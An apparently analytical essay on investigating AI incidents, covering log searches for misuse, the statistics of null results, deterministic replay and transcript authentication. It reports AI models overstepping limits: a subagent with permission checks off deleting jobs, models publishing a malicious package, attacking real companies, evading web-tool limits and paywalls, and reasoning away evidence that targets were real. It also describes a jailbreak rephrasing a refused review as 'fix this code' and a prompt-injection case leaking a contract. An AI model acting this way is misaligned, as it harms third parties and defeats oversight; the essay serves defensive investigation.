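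Casar also objected that, because Anthropic had withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could check its claim that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least study one of the incidents. It also agreed to give METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

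### When the bypass looks like ordinary work

Unexpected internet access is a fairly clear target for a search, but the method that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 offered almost nothing to search for. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

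Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, assessed the report for Anthropic without payment and gave The Atlantic more detail (quoted in Willison, 2026). The testers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. It refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took some further steps by hand. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended for defenders.

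Programmers routinely ask models to fix code. Suppose an operator's logs contain a million such requests, 50 of them from people looking for flaws to attack. A search that returned all million would have perfect recall, but only one result in 20,000 would be a true case. Reading the conversations more closely would help less than usual, because an attacker and the program's maintainer might type the same words and get the same reply.

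Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it built to block the method also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In live use, a false flag is a fairly small nuisance because the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If Anthropic ran the same classifier on old traffic, each false flag could require a reviewer to read a customer's private code.

A narrower query could look for a refused security review followed by a request to fix the same code. It would find people who did what the testers did, but it could also find honest developers who rephrased their requests because Fable's safeguards blocked many harmless ones. The team could instead search the replies for working exploit code, which Fable produced in one of the reported cases. That would probably give a much shorter list, though defenders also write such code to confirm that a flaw is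 real or that a repair has worked.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as a true case, because the government saw a security threat where Anthropic saw routine defensive work. The logs might contain thousands of cases if every successful use of the method counts as a bypass, but none if only uses that helped an attacker count. An operator has to choose a definition before it can calculate recall or precision. The narrower definition would also require evidence from outside the logs, such as signs that someone had later attacked the software whose flaws the model had found.

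Anthropic did not say in its statement of 12 June or its longer account of 30 June whether anyone else had used the method while Fable 5 was publicly available, or whether it had searched for past use. In the first statement, it said that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but this covers only what others had reported, not what a search of the logs might have found. Anthropic could have searched because of its 30-day retention rule, but it may have seen little reason to, since it regarded the method as harmless.

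## What a search that finds nothing shows

An operator that searches its records and finds nothing usually announces that it found no evidence of misuse. That statement would also be true if the operator had never looked. Its value depends on whether the records existed, whether the search covered them, how many real cases it could detect, and whether the people reading the results could recognise harm.

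Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, includes an incident that left no monitoring records to search. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions made the agent start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion, but if the subagent had done something less noticeable, a search of the monitoring records would have found no evidence of it.

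### How many cases a search can miss

If there are N true cases and a search independently finds each with probability r, it misses all of them with probability (1 − r)^N. By the usual convention, finding nothing rules out N cases if this probability is below 5%.

The two-stage search described earlier had a recall of 81%, so it would miss a single case 19% of the time and both of two cases 3.6% of the time (0.19²). If the threshold for ruling out a number of cases is a chance below 5% of missing them all, a null result rules out two or more cases but not one. For a search with a recall of 5%, a null result rules out only 59 or more cases, because the chance of missing all of 58 cases is still slightly above 5%.

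| Chance of finding each case | Most cases a null result still allows |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 81% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 |

The bottom row is realistic. rud.is reports that a monitor reads only a 0.2% sample of some of Anthropic's internal traffic. Another monitor can send it more transcripts, but finding nothing in the sample alone would still be compatible with about 1,500 cases.

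The value of r must account for every way a case can be missed. The hypothetical operator with the 30-day window can search only a quarter of the 120 days since the bypass became possible, and its reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of the true cases they see. If the cases were spread evenly over time, r would be 0.25 × 0.81 × 0.9, or 18.2%, and a null result would allow up to 14 cases. For the 30 searchable days alone, r is 73% and the limit is two cases. An operator that announces a null result should therefore state the period it covers.

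The formula underestimates the chance of missing every session when the misses have a common cause, such as one person reusing the same unusual wording. If the detector always misses that wording, the chance of missing 500 such sessions could be nearly as high as the chance of missing one. A search with 81% recall that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against dozens of unrelated people having used the bypass, but much weaker evidence against one careful person having used it for months.

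The chance that the logs are clean also depends on how likely misuse was to begin with, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that they are clean. If investigators thought there was a 10% chance that someone had used the bypass exactly once, they should lower that estimate to about 2% if the 81% search finds nothing, but only to 9.5% if the 5% search finds nothing.

### Why measured recall is usually too high

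An operator can measure recall only on known cases. These are usually known because a detection method caught them, so the test set never includes cases that evade every method.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. It describes a technique that Anthropic uses on live conversations, in which software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. On Claude Fable 5, the technique flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

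These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out anything it missed. Suppose the classifier finds 60% of the truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment finds 78% of those but only 20% of the rest. Self-assessment's true recall would be 55%, and a null result would allow three cases instead of one.

Zhang and colleagues also report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Searches that relied on those methods would have missed it, even if the methods did well on known cases. The scale of the misuse suggests that the misses had a common cause, since independent misses rarely hide many cases.

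A search can also lose true cases after its detector has found them. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents has a second stage that removes false alarms before anyone reads the results. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but also removed most of the true positives in two of the tests. Thezvi thinks random losses would probably be fine, because enough cases would still get through to reveal a problem, but losses that follow a pattern could hide one completely.

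Operators can test the whole search by planting cases. Staff write sessions that use the bypass, put them into the raw logs without telling the search team, and count how many reach the final list of confirmed cases. This can expose a weak classifier, a folder that nobody searched, or a reviewer who dismisses too many cases.

If the search finds all 50 planted cases, its recall on cases like those is probably at least 94%. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 trials. To derive the rule, let p be the failure rate. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

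Planted cases are limited to attacks that the staff thought of, so a search can find every one and still have no chance of catching an attack they didn't imagine. Holding back a family of variants from the detector's training doesn't remove this limit, because those variants also come from the staff's idea of the bypass.

Real incidents avoid this problem, though there are seldom enough of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. A search with a recall of only 47% would do the same about 5% of the time. At that recall, finding nothing else would not rule out four more incidents of similar severity.

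The test was also fairly easy. All four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same partner, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the wider search. The result shows that the search worked on this kind of incident and that it included the relevant files, which had been left out in July. An incident that began in some other way could look quite different.

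Random samples of unflagged sessions don't depend on anyone's idea of what the bypass looks like, but they're a poor way to find rare events. If the hypothetical operator's reviewers read 3,000 random sessions out of 60 million and found nothing, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at 60,000 cases. Lowering that limit to 300 would mean reading 600,000 sessions. Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the filter's threshold, where missed cases are probably more common. The results would apply only to those sessions, so reviewers would need a separate sample to draw conclusions about the rest.

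### What the searchers counted as a case

A null result also depends on how severe a case had to be for the operator to count it. Anthropic's null result in September covered only cases at least as severe as the four known incidents. A month later, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

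Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and says those found so far had minimal real-world impact. But some involved websites run by US government agencies, and an agency might have set a different threshold for what counts as serious. That agency would have learned nothing about its own website from September's null result.

A statement about selected cases can sound like a null result without being one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), none of the misuse cases in that report involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one of illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs without permission to train another model. This doesn't show that misuse of the company's strongest models was rare, because the report contains only the most notable and novel operations that Anthropic had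 identified and disrupted. It gives no rate of misuse for any model, and it can't include operations that nobody detected.

### What Anthropic learned from its human-feedback platforms

The August Risk Report describes a search that found nothing, and enough numbers have been published to analyze that result. The search covered the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for eleven months. In that time, the roughly 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the setting responsible, which turned off both blocking and logging, was meant only for internal use.

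For those eleven months, the log of flags from these platforms would have been empty whatever the contractors typed. In the formula, r was zero, so the chance of missing every case was 100%. The empty log was therefore not evidence of good behaviour, even if every contractor behaved well.

Anthropic searched the raw transcripts instead. rud.is describes the search as covering retained transcripts, so its result can't extend to any that Anthropic no longer had. The 1,197 transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged fall into three groups. Each supports a different conclusion, as do the transcripts it didn't flag:

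| Group | Size | Read by staff | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, from neither of the groups below | 62 transcripts | All 62 | No clearly concerning misuse here, if the readers judged correctly |
| Flagged, from red-teaming | 378 transcripts | 30, chosen at random | No more than 34 concerning transcripts, with 95% confidence |
| Flagged, from Anthropic's own teams | 757 transcripts | None reported | Only that the messages came from Anthropic's teams |
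| Not flagged | Nearly all of the 133 million exchanges | None reported | Depends entirely on Sonnet 5's recall |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the top row, so there is no sampling error. The finding of "no clearly concerning misuse" still depends on their judgement, because they found a handful of ambiguous conversations and did not count them as clearly concerning.

Assuming that Anthropic drew the 30 red-teaming transcripts from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/30, or 10%, which is about 38 transcripts. The exact limit is 34, because the 30 made up a noticeable share of a small group. The true number may well be zero, but 30 clean transcripts aren't enough to establish that, and they provide no limit for the other groups.

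Reviewers would find misuse hardest to recognise in red-teaming. A red-teamer's job is to write requests that look like an attacker's, so a real attacker in that job could produce the same transcript as an honest colleague. This is plausible, since The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less demanding of the two kinds of weapons threat it assesses, which involves known weapons. To tell the attacker from the colleague, reviewers would need to see each person's assignments and other sessions.

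The largest uncertainty is about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is gives a recall figure for this search. A search that found nothing could still have missed one harmful transcript outside the groups that Anthropic set aside if recall was 81%, or 58 if it was 5%. A search focused on human turns could also miss a harmless-looking question that got a dangerous answer.

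Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would not have helped much, because finding 3,000 clean ones would still be consistent with 133,000 bad ones overall. Sampling people would work better. If reviewers checked everything that 3,000 randomly chosen contractors had written and found nothing, they could estimate that no more than about 50 of the 50,000 contractors were misusers. Each person averaged 2,660 exchanges, so a model would have to do most of the reading, and its recall would matter here too.

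The search is therefore reasonable evidence that contractors did not openly use these platforms for biological-weapons work on a large scale, but it can't show that nobody did. Anthropic still concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is's summary of the reasoning, meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated use over weeks.

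If that is right, the null result is also stronger. If someone had 60 relevant conversations, a search with 5% recall would miss all 60 less than 5% of the time, assuming the misses were independent. But thezvi doubts the premise, because an attacker might be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, and a single conversation could then help substantially. That attacker might leave one short transcript, which is the kind of evidence this search was most likely to miss. Even so, thezvi finds Anthropic's overall rating of biological risk as low but not negligible reasonable for now.

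Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its safeguards. Its first Risk Report, in February, had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since changed its February rating from very low to low. A rating based on the classifiers' measured performance could not account for traffic that never reached them.

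thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about most, and would expect anyone who claimed to have got past the classifiers to have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak that beat them. The same platforms had already provided another example. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, without blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip. The company closed the route the same day, but it had been open for several weeks.

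Outside reviewers working for METR examined a different part of the Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning in the human-feedback section in a similar way, but they would need access to the transcripts to measure Sonnet 5's recall.

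Anthropic could have found the gap itself by sending one obviously prohibited biology question through the contractor platform each week and checking that the classifier blocked and logged it. The first test in May 2025 would have failed.

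## Re-running a recorded session when the output is random

When a search finds something, investigators have a transcript, and an obvious next step is replay, which means running the model again on the recorded inputs to reproduce or check what it did. In the example of the supplier's poisoned web page, the company has a transcript in which its agent reads the page and emails a confidential contract to an outside address. Its investigators might use replay to show that the transcript is authentic, meaning that the model really wrote that text in response to that input. They might also want to reproduce the email so that they can test a repair, or to estimate how often the agent would do it again, since a failure in half of all runs calls for a different response from a failure in one run out of 10,000.

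Randomness is a serious obstacle to reproducing a session exactly, a smaller one to authenticating it, and hardly any obstacle to estimating a frequency.

### Why the same input can give a different output

A language model gives every token a score, the logit, and the serving software turns these scores into probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard formula, where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature:

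p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If only two tokens are possible and their logits are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, its probability approaches 100%, so at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

At higher temperatures, the software draws tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. One common method draws a number between 0 and 1, adds up the tokens' probabilities in order, and picks the token that brings the total above that number. Another, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest result. The same seed can give different tokens under the two methods, so an investigator needs to know which one the software used.

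A known seed or a temperature of 0 ought to make the output repeatable. It often doesn't, because computers round. They store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
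- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper sum, rounding removes the 0.1 when the computer adds it to such a large number. A model's logits come from a huge number of additions, so doing those additions in a different order usually changes the logits' last digits.

Such a small change affects the text only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the seed produces 0.7310 and the first token has a probability of 0.7311, so the software picks it. If rounding lowers that probability to 0.7309, the software picks the other token, and the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under ordinary load. The two versions of a reply commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after one token differed, the rest did too. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that these flips are rare at temperature 0 and occur at near-ties.

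A server handles many users' requests together in a batch and chooses its calculation routines partly by the size of the batch. Different routines add numbers in different orders, so a reply written at a busy moment can differ from one written at a quiet moment. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server computes exactly the same result. Engineers often blame the varying order of additions on the thousands of calculations a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel, which may finish in any order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models.

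Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this by keeping one request fixed and changing its neighbours. The number of neighbours often changed the results, but their text never did. This is good news for privacy, because an investigator who wants to repeat a calculation exactly can fill the batch with dummy text and leave other customers' prompts alone. (Cankaya did find a few compressed models whose results varied even with everything fixed, because one routine really did add numbers in whatever order they arrived.)

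Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception to the finding about neighbours. These models send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) warn in *DiFR* that when an expert can take only a limited number of tokens at once, other requests in the batch can affect which experts process a given token. An investigator replaying a session from such a model might therefore need the text of those requests too.

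Other changes build up in the months between a session and its investigation. The provider may have retired the model or given its name to a newer release. Even with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), new software can alter the results. When Cankaya moved one model from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs, the model's internal values changed by 1% to 5%. An agent's surroundings also change. The supplier may have taken down the page, the browsing tool may now strip out hidden text, and the employee's mailbox holds two more months of messages. A re-run with live tools tests today's system, which may be worth doing, but it is weak evidence of what happened on the day.

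### A thousand answers at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so an investigator trying to reproduce a recorded reply would have had at most about an 8% chance of getting it on a single try.

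All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged because the batch size varied, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City". Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

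The fix slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines, or 42 after some improvement. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

Newer measurements show that the slowdown depends heavily on the setup. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested two models on four GPUs with the two main open-source programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM. Each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as usual in SGLang's deterministic mode, and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. Their own method, which keeps most of the fast routines and fixes only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical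 report on a large Chinese model, also describes batch-invariant routines with "minimal performance overhead".

Xin and colleagues also show that changing only the load on the server changed the model's answer, not just its wording, on 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

An operator may want repeatable output for only some of its traffic, but switching it on for a few requests can slow down all the others. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use slower routines and the rate fell to about 415. Their alternative generates every reply at full speed, then recalculates recent tokens in blocks of fixed size, but only for the requests that need repeatable output. If a token differs, the server returns to that point and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed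 no correction. *MarginGate* describes a narrower version for temperature 0, which rechecks only the steps where the top tokens have similar scores. These made up 15% to 19% of steps in the two models tested. With methods like these, an operator could use repeatable output for its riskiest sessions, such as cybersecurity evaluations, and not for ordinary chats.

vLLM and SGLang, the two main serving programs, now support repeatable output, but operators have to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware and that the developers have tested on many models, including mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.1. vLLM's *Reproducibility* limits the guarantee of identical results to runs on the same hardware and vLLM version. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode in which each request can carry its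 own seed, which makes output repeatable above temperature 0 as well.

If operators turn on a deterministic mode only after an incident, the replay will produce the same text every time, but that text may not match the transcript because the original server added its numbers in a different order.

With Cankaya's method, operators can keep the fast routines and still replay sessions exactly if they record the GPU type, the exact weights, how they divided the model among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. A server that reads some users' prompts and writes other users' replies in the same step must also log which it was doing for each request and how long each text was. Operators also need to record the sampling settings and seed. Two A100 cards rented from separate companies gave identical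 results, so investigators don't need the original machine.

They may not need the same type of GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and for one small model, Qwen3-4B, it matched the GPUs' intermediate results bit for bit. That could help once a data centre has scrapped its old hardware, although the program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models.

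Where exact replay works, the investigator only has to compare two strings of bytes to check a record, as *EigenAI* (2026) points out.

### The chance of getting the same text again

Most operators have neither the seed nor the batch sizes for an old session. Without the seed, the chance that a model writes the same text again is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each calculated from the text before it:

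P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Surprisal, defined as −ln p and measured in nats, is easier to work with. A token with a probability of 74% has a surprisal of about 0.3 nats. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding surprisals, so for 500 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3, the chance of an exact match is e^(−500 × 0.3), or e⁻¹⁵⁰. That is about 7 in 10⁶⁶, too small for repeated attempts to help in practice. Even a very predictable 500-token text, with an average surprisal of 0.01, would match only about once in 150 attempts.

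Investigators seldom care about the exact wording. The tool call that sent the contract might be only 20 tokens long and quite predictable once the agent had decided to send it. With an average surprisal of 0.05 nats per token, it has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of coming out exactly the same. The agent is even more likely to send the contract in some form, because it can leak the file with a different subject line or after different reasoning. A replay that fails to reproduce the text is therefore no evidence that the action was a fluke or that somebody made up the transcript.

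### Scoring the recorded text

Investigators can check whether a transcript is authentic without having the model generate any text. They feed it the recorded prompt and reply and, at each position in the reply, look up the probability it assigns to the recorded next token. If the model now ranks a different token highest, they note the difference and continue with the recorded one, so that one mismatch doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. Scoring is also faster than generating because the model can process the whole text at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times.

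The scores can settle which of two model versions wrote a reply. Suppose a provider was running releases A and B under the same name, and the log doesn't show which one answered. For a reply of three tokens, A gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and B gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplied together, these are 0.432 and 0.189, so the reply is 2.3 times as likely under A. This number is the likelihood ratio. For longer texts, investigators can calculate it from the average surprisals S_A and S_B:

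likelihood ratio = e^(n × (S_B − S_A))

If a 500-token reply has an average surprisal of 0.30 nats under A and 0.33 under B, the likelihood ratio in favor of A is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Even if A handled only 1% of the traffic, the odds would be about 33,000 to 1 that A produced the reply. With the same averages, a 20-token tool call would give a ratio of only 1.8, which barely distinguishes A from B. Investigators should therefore score as much of the session as they have.

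The ratio only compares A and B, so it will still favor one of them, perhaps by a wide margin, if a third release wrote the reply. Investigators can guard against this by having A generate replies to similar prompts and checking that the recorded reply has about the same surprisal. They also need the exact text the model received, because a missing system prompt can make genuine output look improbable.

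That sensitivity can also expose tampering. If somebody deleted the hidden instructions from the stored copy of the supplier's page, the transcript would show the agent writing an email address it had never seen. If the address is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole address has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. But a replaced adjective in a chatty reply would probably go unnoticed.

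### Checking records against the seed

A recorded seed makes scoring much more powerful because it almost always narrows many plausible replies to one correct token at each step. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses this. The checker recalculates the logits, adds the random amounts that the seed produces, and finds the token with the highest total. If the record contains a different token, the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals. Rounding can explain the small gaps that come from near-ties, while a wrong model or an edited text tends to produce larger ones.

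The tests of Token-DiFR covered three models, with 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each setup. Over 98% of tokens matched when the setup was the one claimed. A model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each stood in for a provider secretly running something else. Token-DiFR told this model from the real one almost perfectly using 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (on this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at false-positive rates of up to 1%. Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a model that compressed only its working memory. That is more than many chats contain but less than a long agent session.

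Without the seed, investigators can use average surprisal instead. Karvonen and colleagues found that this needs roughly 5 to 10 times as much text to detect changes such as compression. It is also easier to fool, because a dishonest provider can adjust the temperature of a cheaper model until its average matches.

Differences in hardware can hide small changes too. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.0 from 1.1 when the honest comparison data came from several types of GPU, but it could when the checker used the same setup as the provider. An operator that replaces its GPUs every few years might therefore keep a few old ones to check old records.

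Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest replies fail to match their seed. They scored 250 replies from each of four models:

| Model | Type | Tokens that differed | Replies with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% |
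| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% |

Depending on the model, 13% to 59% of replies matched the output expected from their seed at every token. That is far higher than e⁻¹⁵⁰, but an investigator who treated any mismatch as a sign of forgery would often accuse honest operators. The mixture-of-experts models had three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the dense models, which send every token through the whole network. This might be because a small rounding error can send a token to a different expert and cause a larger error, but four models are too few to establish that.

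Where mismatches occur is more informative than how many there are. Where the top two tokens were closest, 10% to 40% of tokens differed, but where one token was clearly ahead, fewer than 0.1% did. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use this difference in a test that adds up evidence over many replies. The test estimates the normal rate of mismatches from honest replies, then raises or lowers a running score after each new reply. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs, and it raised none in their tests on honest replies. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and serving software are the same as when the normal rate was estimated, so testing an old session requires honest replies from the old system.

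Operators can make the check more sensitive by storing a small fingerprint with each reply. Karvonen and colleagues reduce some of the model's internal values to a fingerprint of a few bytes per token, sometimes less than one byte. Two tokens were then enough to detect 4-bit compression without a seed.

A fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. A dishonest operator could write any reply, run it through the model and store the resulting fingerprint. A recorded seed makes forgery harder, but an operator with the model and the seed could still delete an embarrassing line from the prompt, generate a new reply, and have a record that passes every test in this section. Investigators can rule this out only if someone else has held a copy or a hash of the original since before the operator had a reason to change it.

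All these checks require the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that an outside auditor send ordinary-looking requests to a provider, which must then prove that its answers were close enough to what the claimed model would produce. This could show that a provider is running the claimed model now, but it can't authenticate an old session that nobody audited.

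### Replaying an agent without touching the real world

Replaying an agent with live tools is dangerous. In the supplier case, a successful replay would email the contract to the attacker a second time. Even opening the web page could warn the attacker that somebody was investigating.

Investigators can avoid this by replacing each tool with a stand-in that returns the recorded result. They start the model with the original system prompt and the employee's request. When the model calls the tool to open the supplier's page, the stand-in finds that call in the transcript and returns the stored text, including the hidden instructions. When the model calls the tool to send the email, the stand-in returns the recorded success message and sends nothing. The replay should also run on a machine without network access, in case a tool has no stand-in or the stand-in has a bug.

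Several details can spoil such a replay. An agent may read a file, change it and read it again, so the stand-in has to return results in their original order, not just by file name. The clock should show the original date, because the agent may treat a deadline or a price list differently if the date is two months later. If the agent handed work to subagents, the investigators also need the subagents' tool results. The OpenClaw transcripts described in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* would supply most of what a stand-in needs, but the agent's memory files may have changed since.

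If the investigators only want to score the session, they feed in the model's recorded messages along with the tool results, and the replay follows the transcript to the end. If they let the model write new messages, it will sooner or later make a call that isn't in the transcript, such as opening a fourth supplier's page, and they will have no recorded result to give it.

Operators can then stop the run and count only what happened up to that point, which is safe but discards many runs. They can restore the agent's machine from a copy, if the operator made one, so that files and commands work as before. Or they can have another language model invent a plausible result. This keeps the run going, but an odd result might lead the agent to treat the session as a test, which could change what it does.

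### Estimating how often it would happen again

To estimate a frequency, investigators run the session many times with new seeds, so that the output varies, and count how often the agent sends the contract. If it does so in 12 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. Small rounding differences hardly affect this estimate, so investigators don't need to know the batch sizes or switch on a deterministic mode.

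If the agent never sends the contract in 100 runs, the rate is below about 3% by the rule of three. That doesn't cast doubt on the transcript, because an operator with 60 million stored sessions will come across failures that are very rare in any one session. If this failure happens once in 10,000 runs, investigators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Investigators can save effort by splitting a rare failure into stages. Suppose the agent opens the page containing hidden instructions in 1 run out of 20, accepts the instructions in 1 of 20 of those cases, and gets past the company's checks in 1 of 20 of those. The overall rate is 1 in 8,000, but investigators can estimate the rate for each stage with a few hundred runs. They should start each later stage from many different runs that got that far, because the recorded session may have reached it in an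 unusual way.

The starting point also determines what the estimate means. Runs that start with the employee's request measure the risk to the next employee who asks for the same thing. Runs that start just after the agent has read the page measure how persuasive the hidden text is, and will usually give a much higher figure. An investigator who reports the higher figure as the risk of using the agent could badly overstate it. (Editing the transcript before each run turns the same method into a search for causes.)

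### What to keep for each purpose

| Purpose | Minimum record | What investigators can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a transcript is authentic | Exact input and output tokens, including tool results; the model's weights; sampling settings. A seed makes the check much stronger, and a copy or hash held elsewhere guards against a forged session | Batch sizes, working tools |
| Reproducing an action exactly | All of the above, plus the seed and sampling method, GPU type, software versions, division among GPUs, tool results in order, and either batch sizes or a batch-invariant mode at the time | Live tools |
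| Estimating how often it would recur | Exact input up to the starting point, the same model version, sampling settings, tool results, and a safe substitute for tools once runs depart from the transcript | The seed, batch sizes, and the original output after the starting point |

A company that uses someone else's closed model can estimate a frequency through the provider's ordinary service, but only until the provider retires that version. It should do those runs early or ask the provider to keep the model available. For the other two purposes, it relies on the provider, which must have kept the weights. Keeping weights takes little storage compared with keeping transcripts. A copy of a one-terabyte model takes up less than a third of the space the hypothetical operator would need for the full text of one day's requests.

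## Working out why the model acted as it did

Running a session many times can show how often a model would repeat an action, but not why it acted. To look for reasons, investigators can read the chain of thought, question the model at some point in the transcript, edit the transcript and rerun it, or examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Anthropic used all four methods on three of its 2026 incidents and withdrew part of its first explanation as a result.

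In these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company it had mistaken for its fictional target, and an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system. The research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, had gone looking for its target machine after it shut down automatically.

In July, Anthropic attributed Claude's actions to a belief that its targets were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on the models' reasoning, which regularly referred to the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic thought this reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. This affects the remedy, because a model that reasons towards whatever lets it finish the task may explain away the better information that an honestly mistaken model needs.

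### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5's reasoning treated the tool output as part of a simulation for 72% of its actions and didn't address whether it was real for 27%. It clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1%. In one of these, action 81, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real users and not acceptable, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

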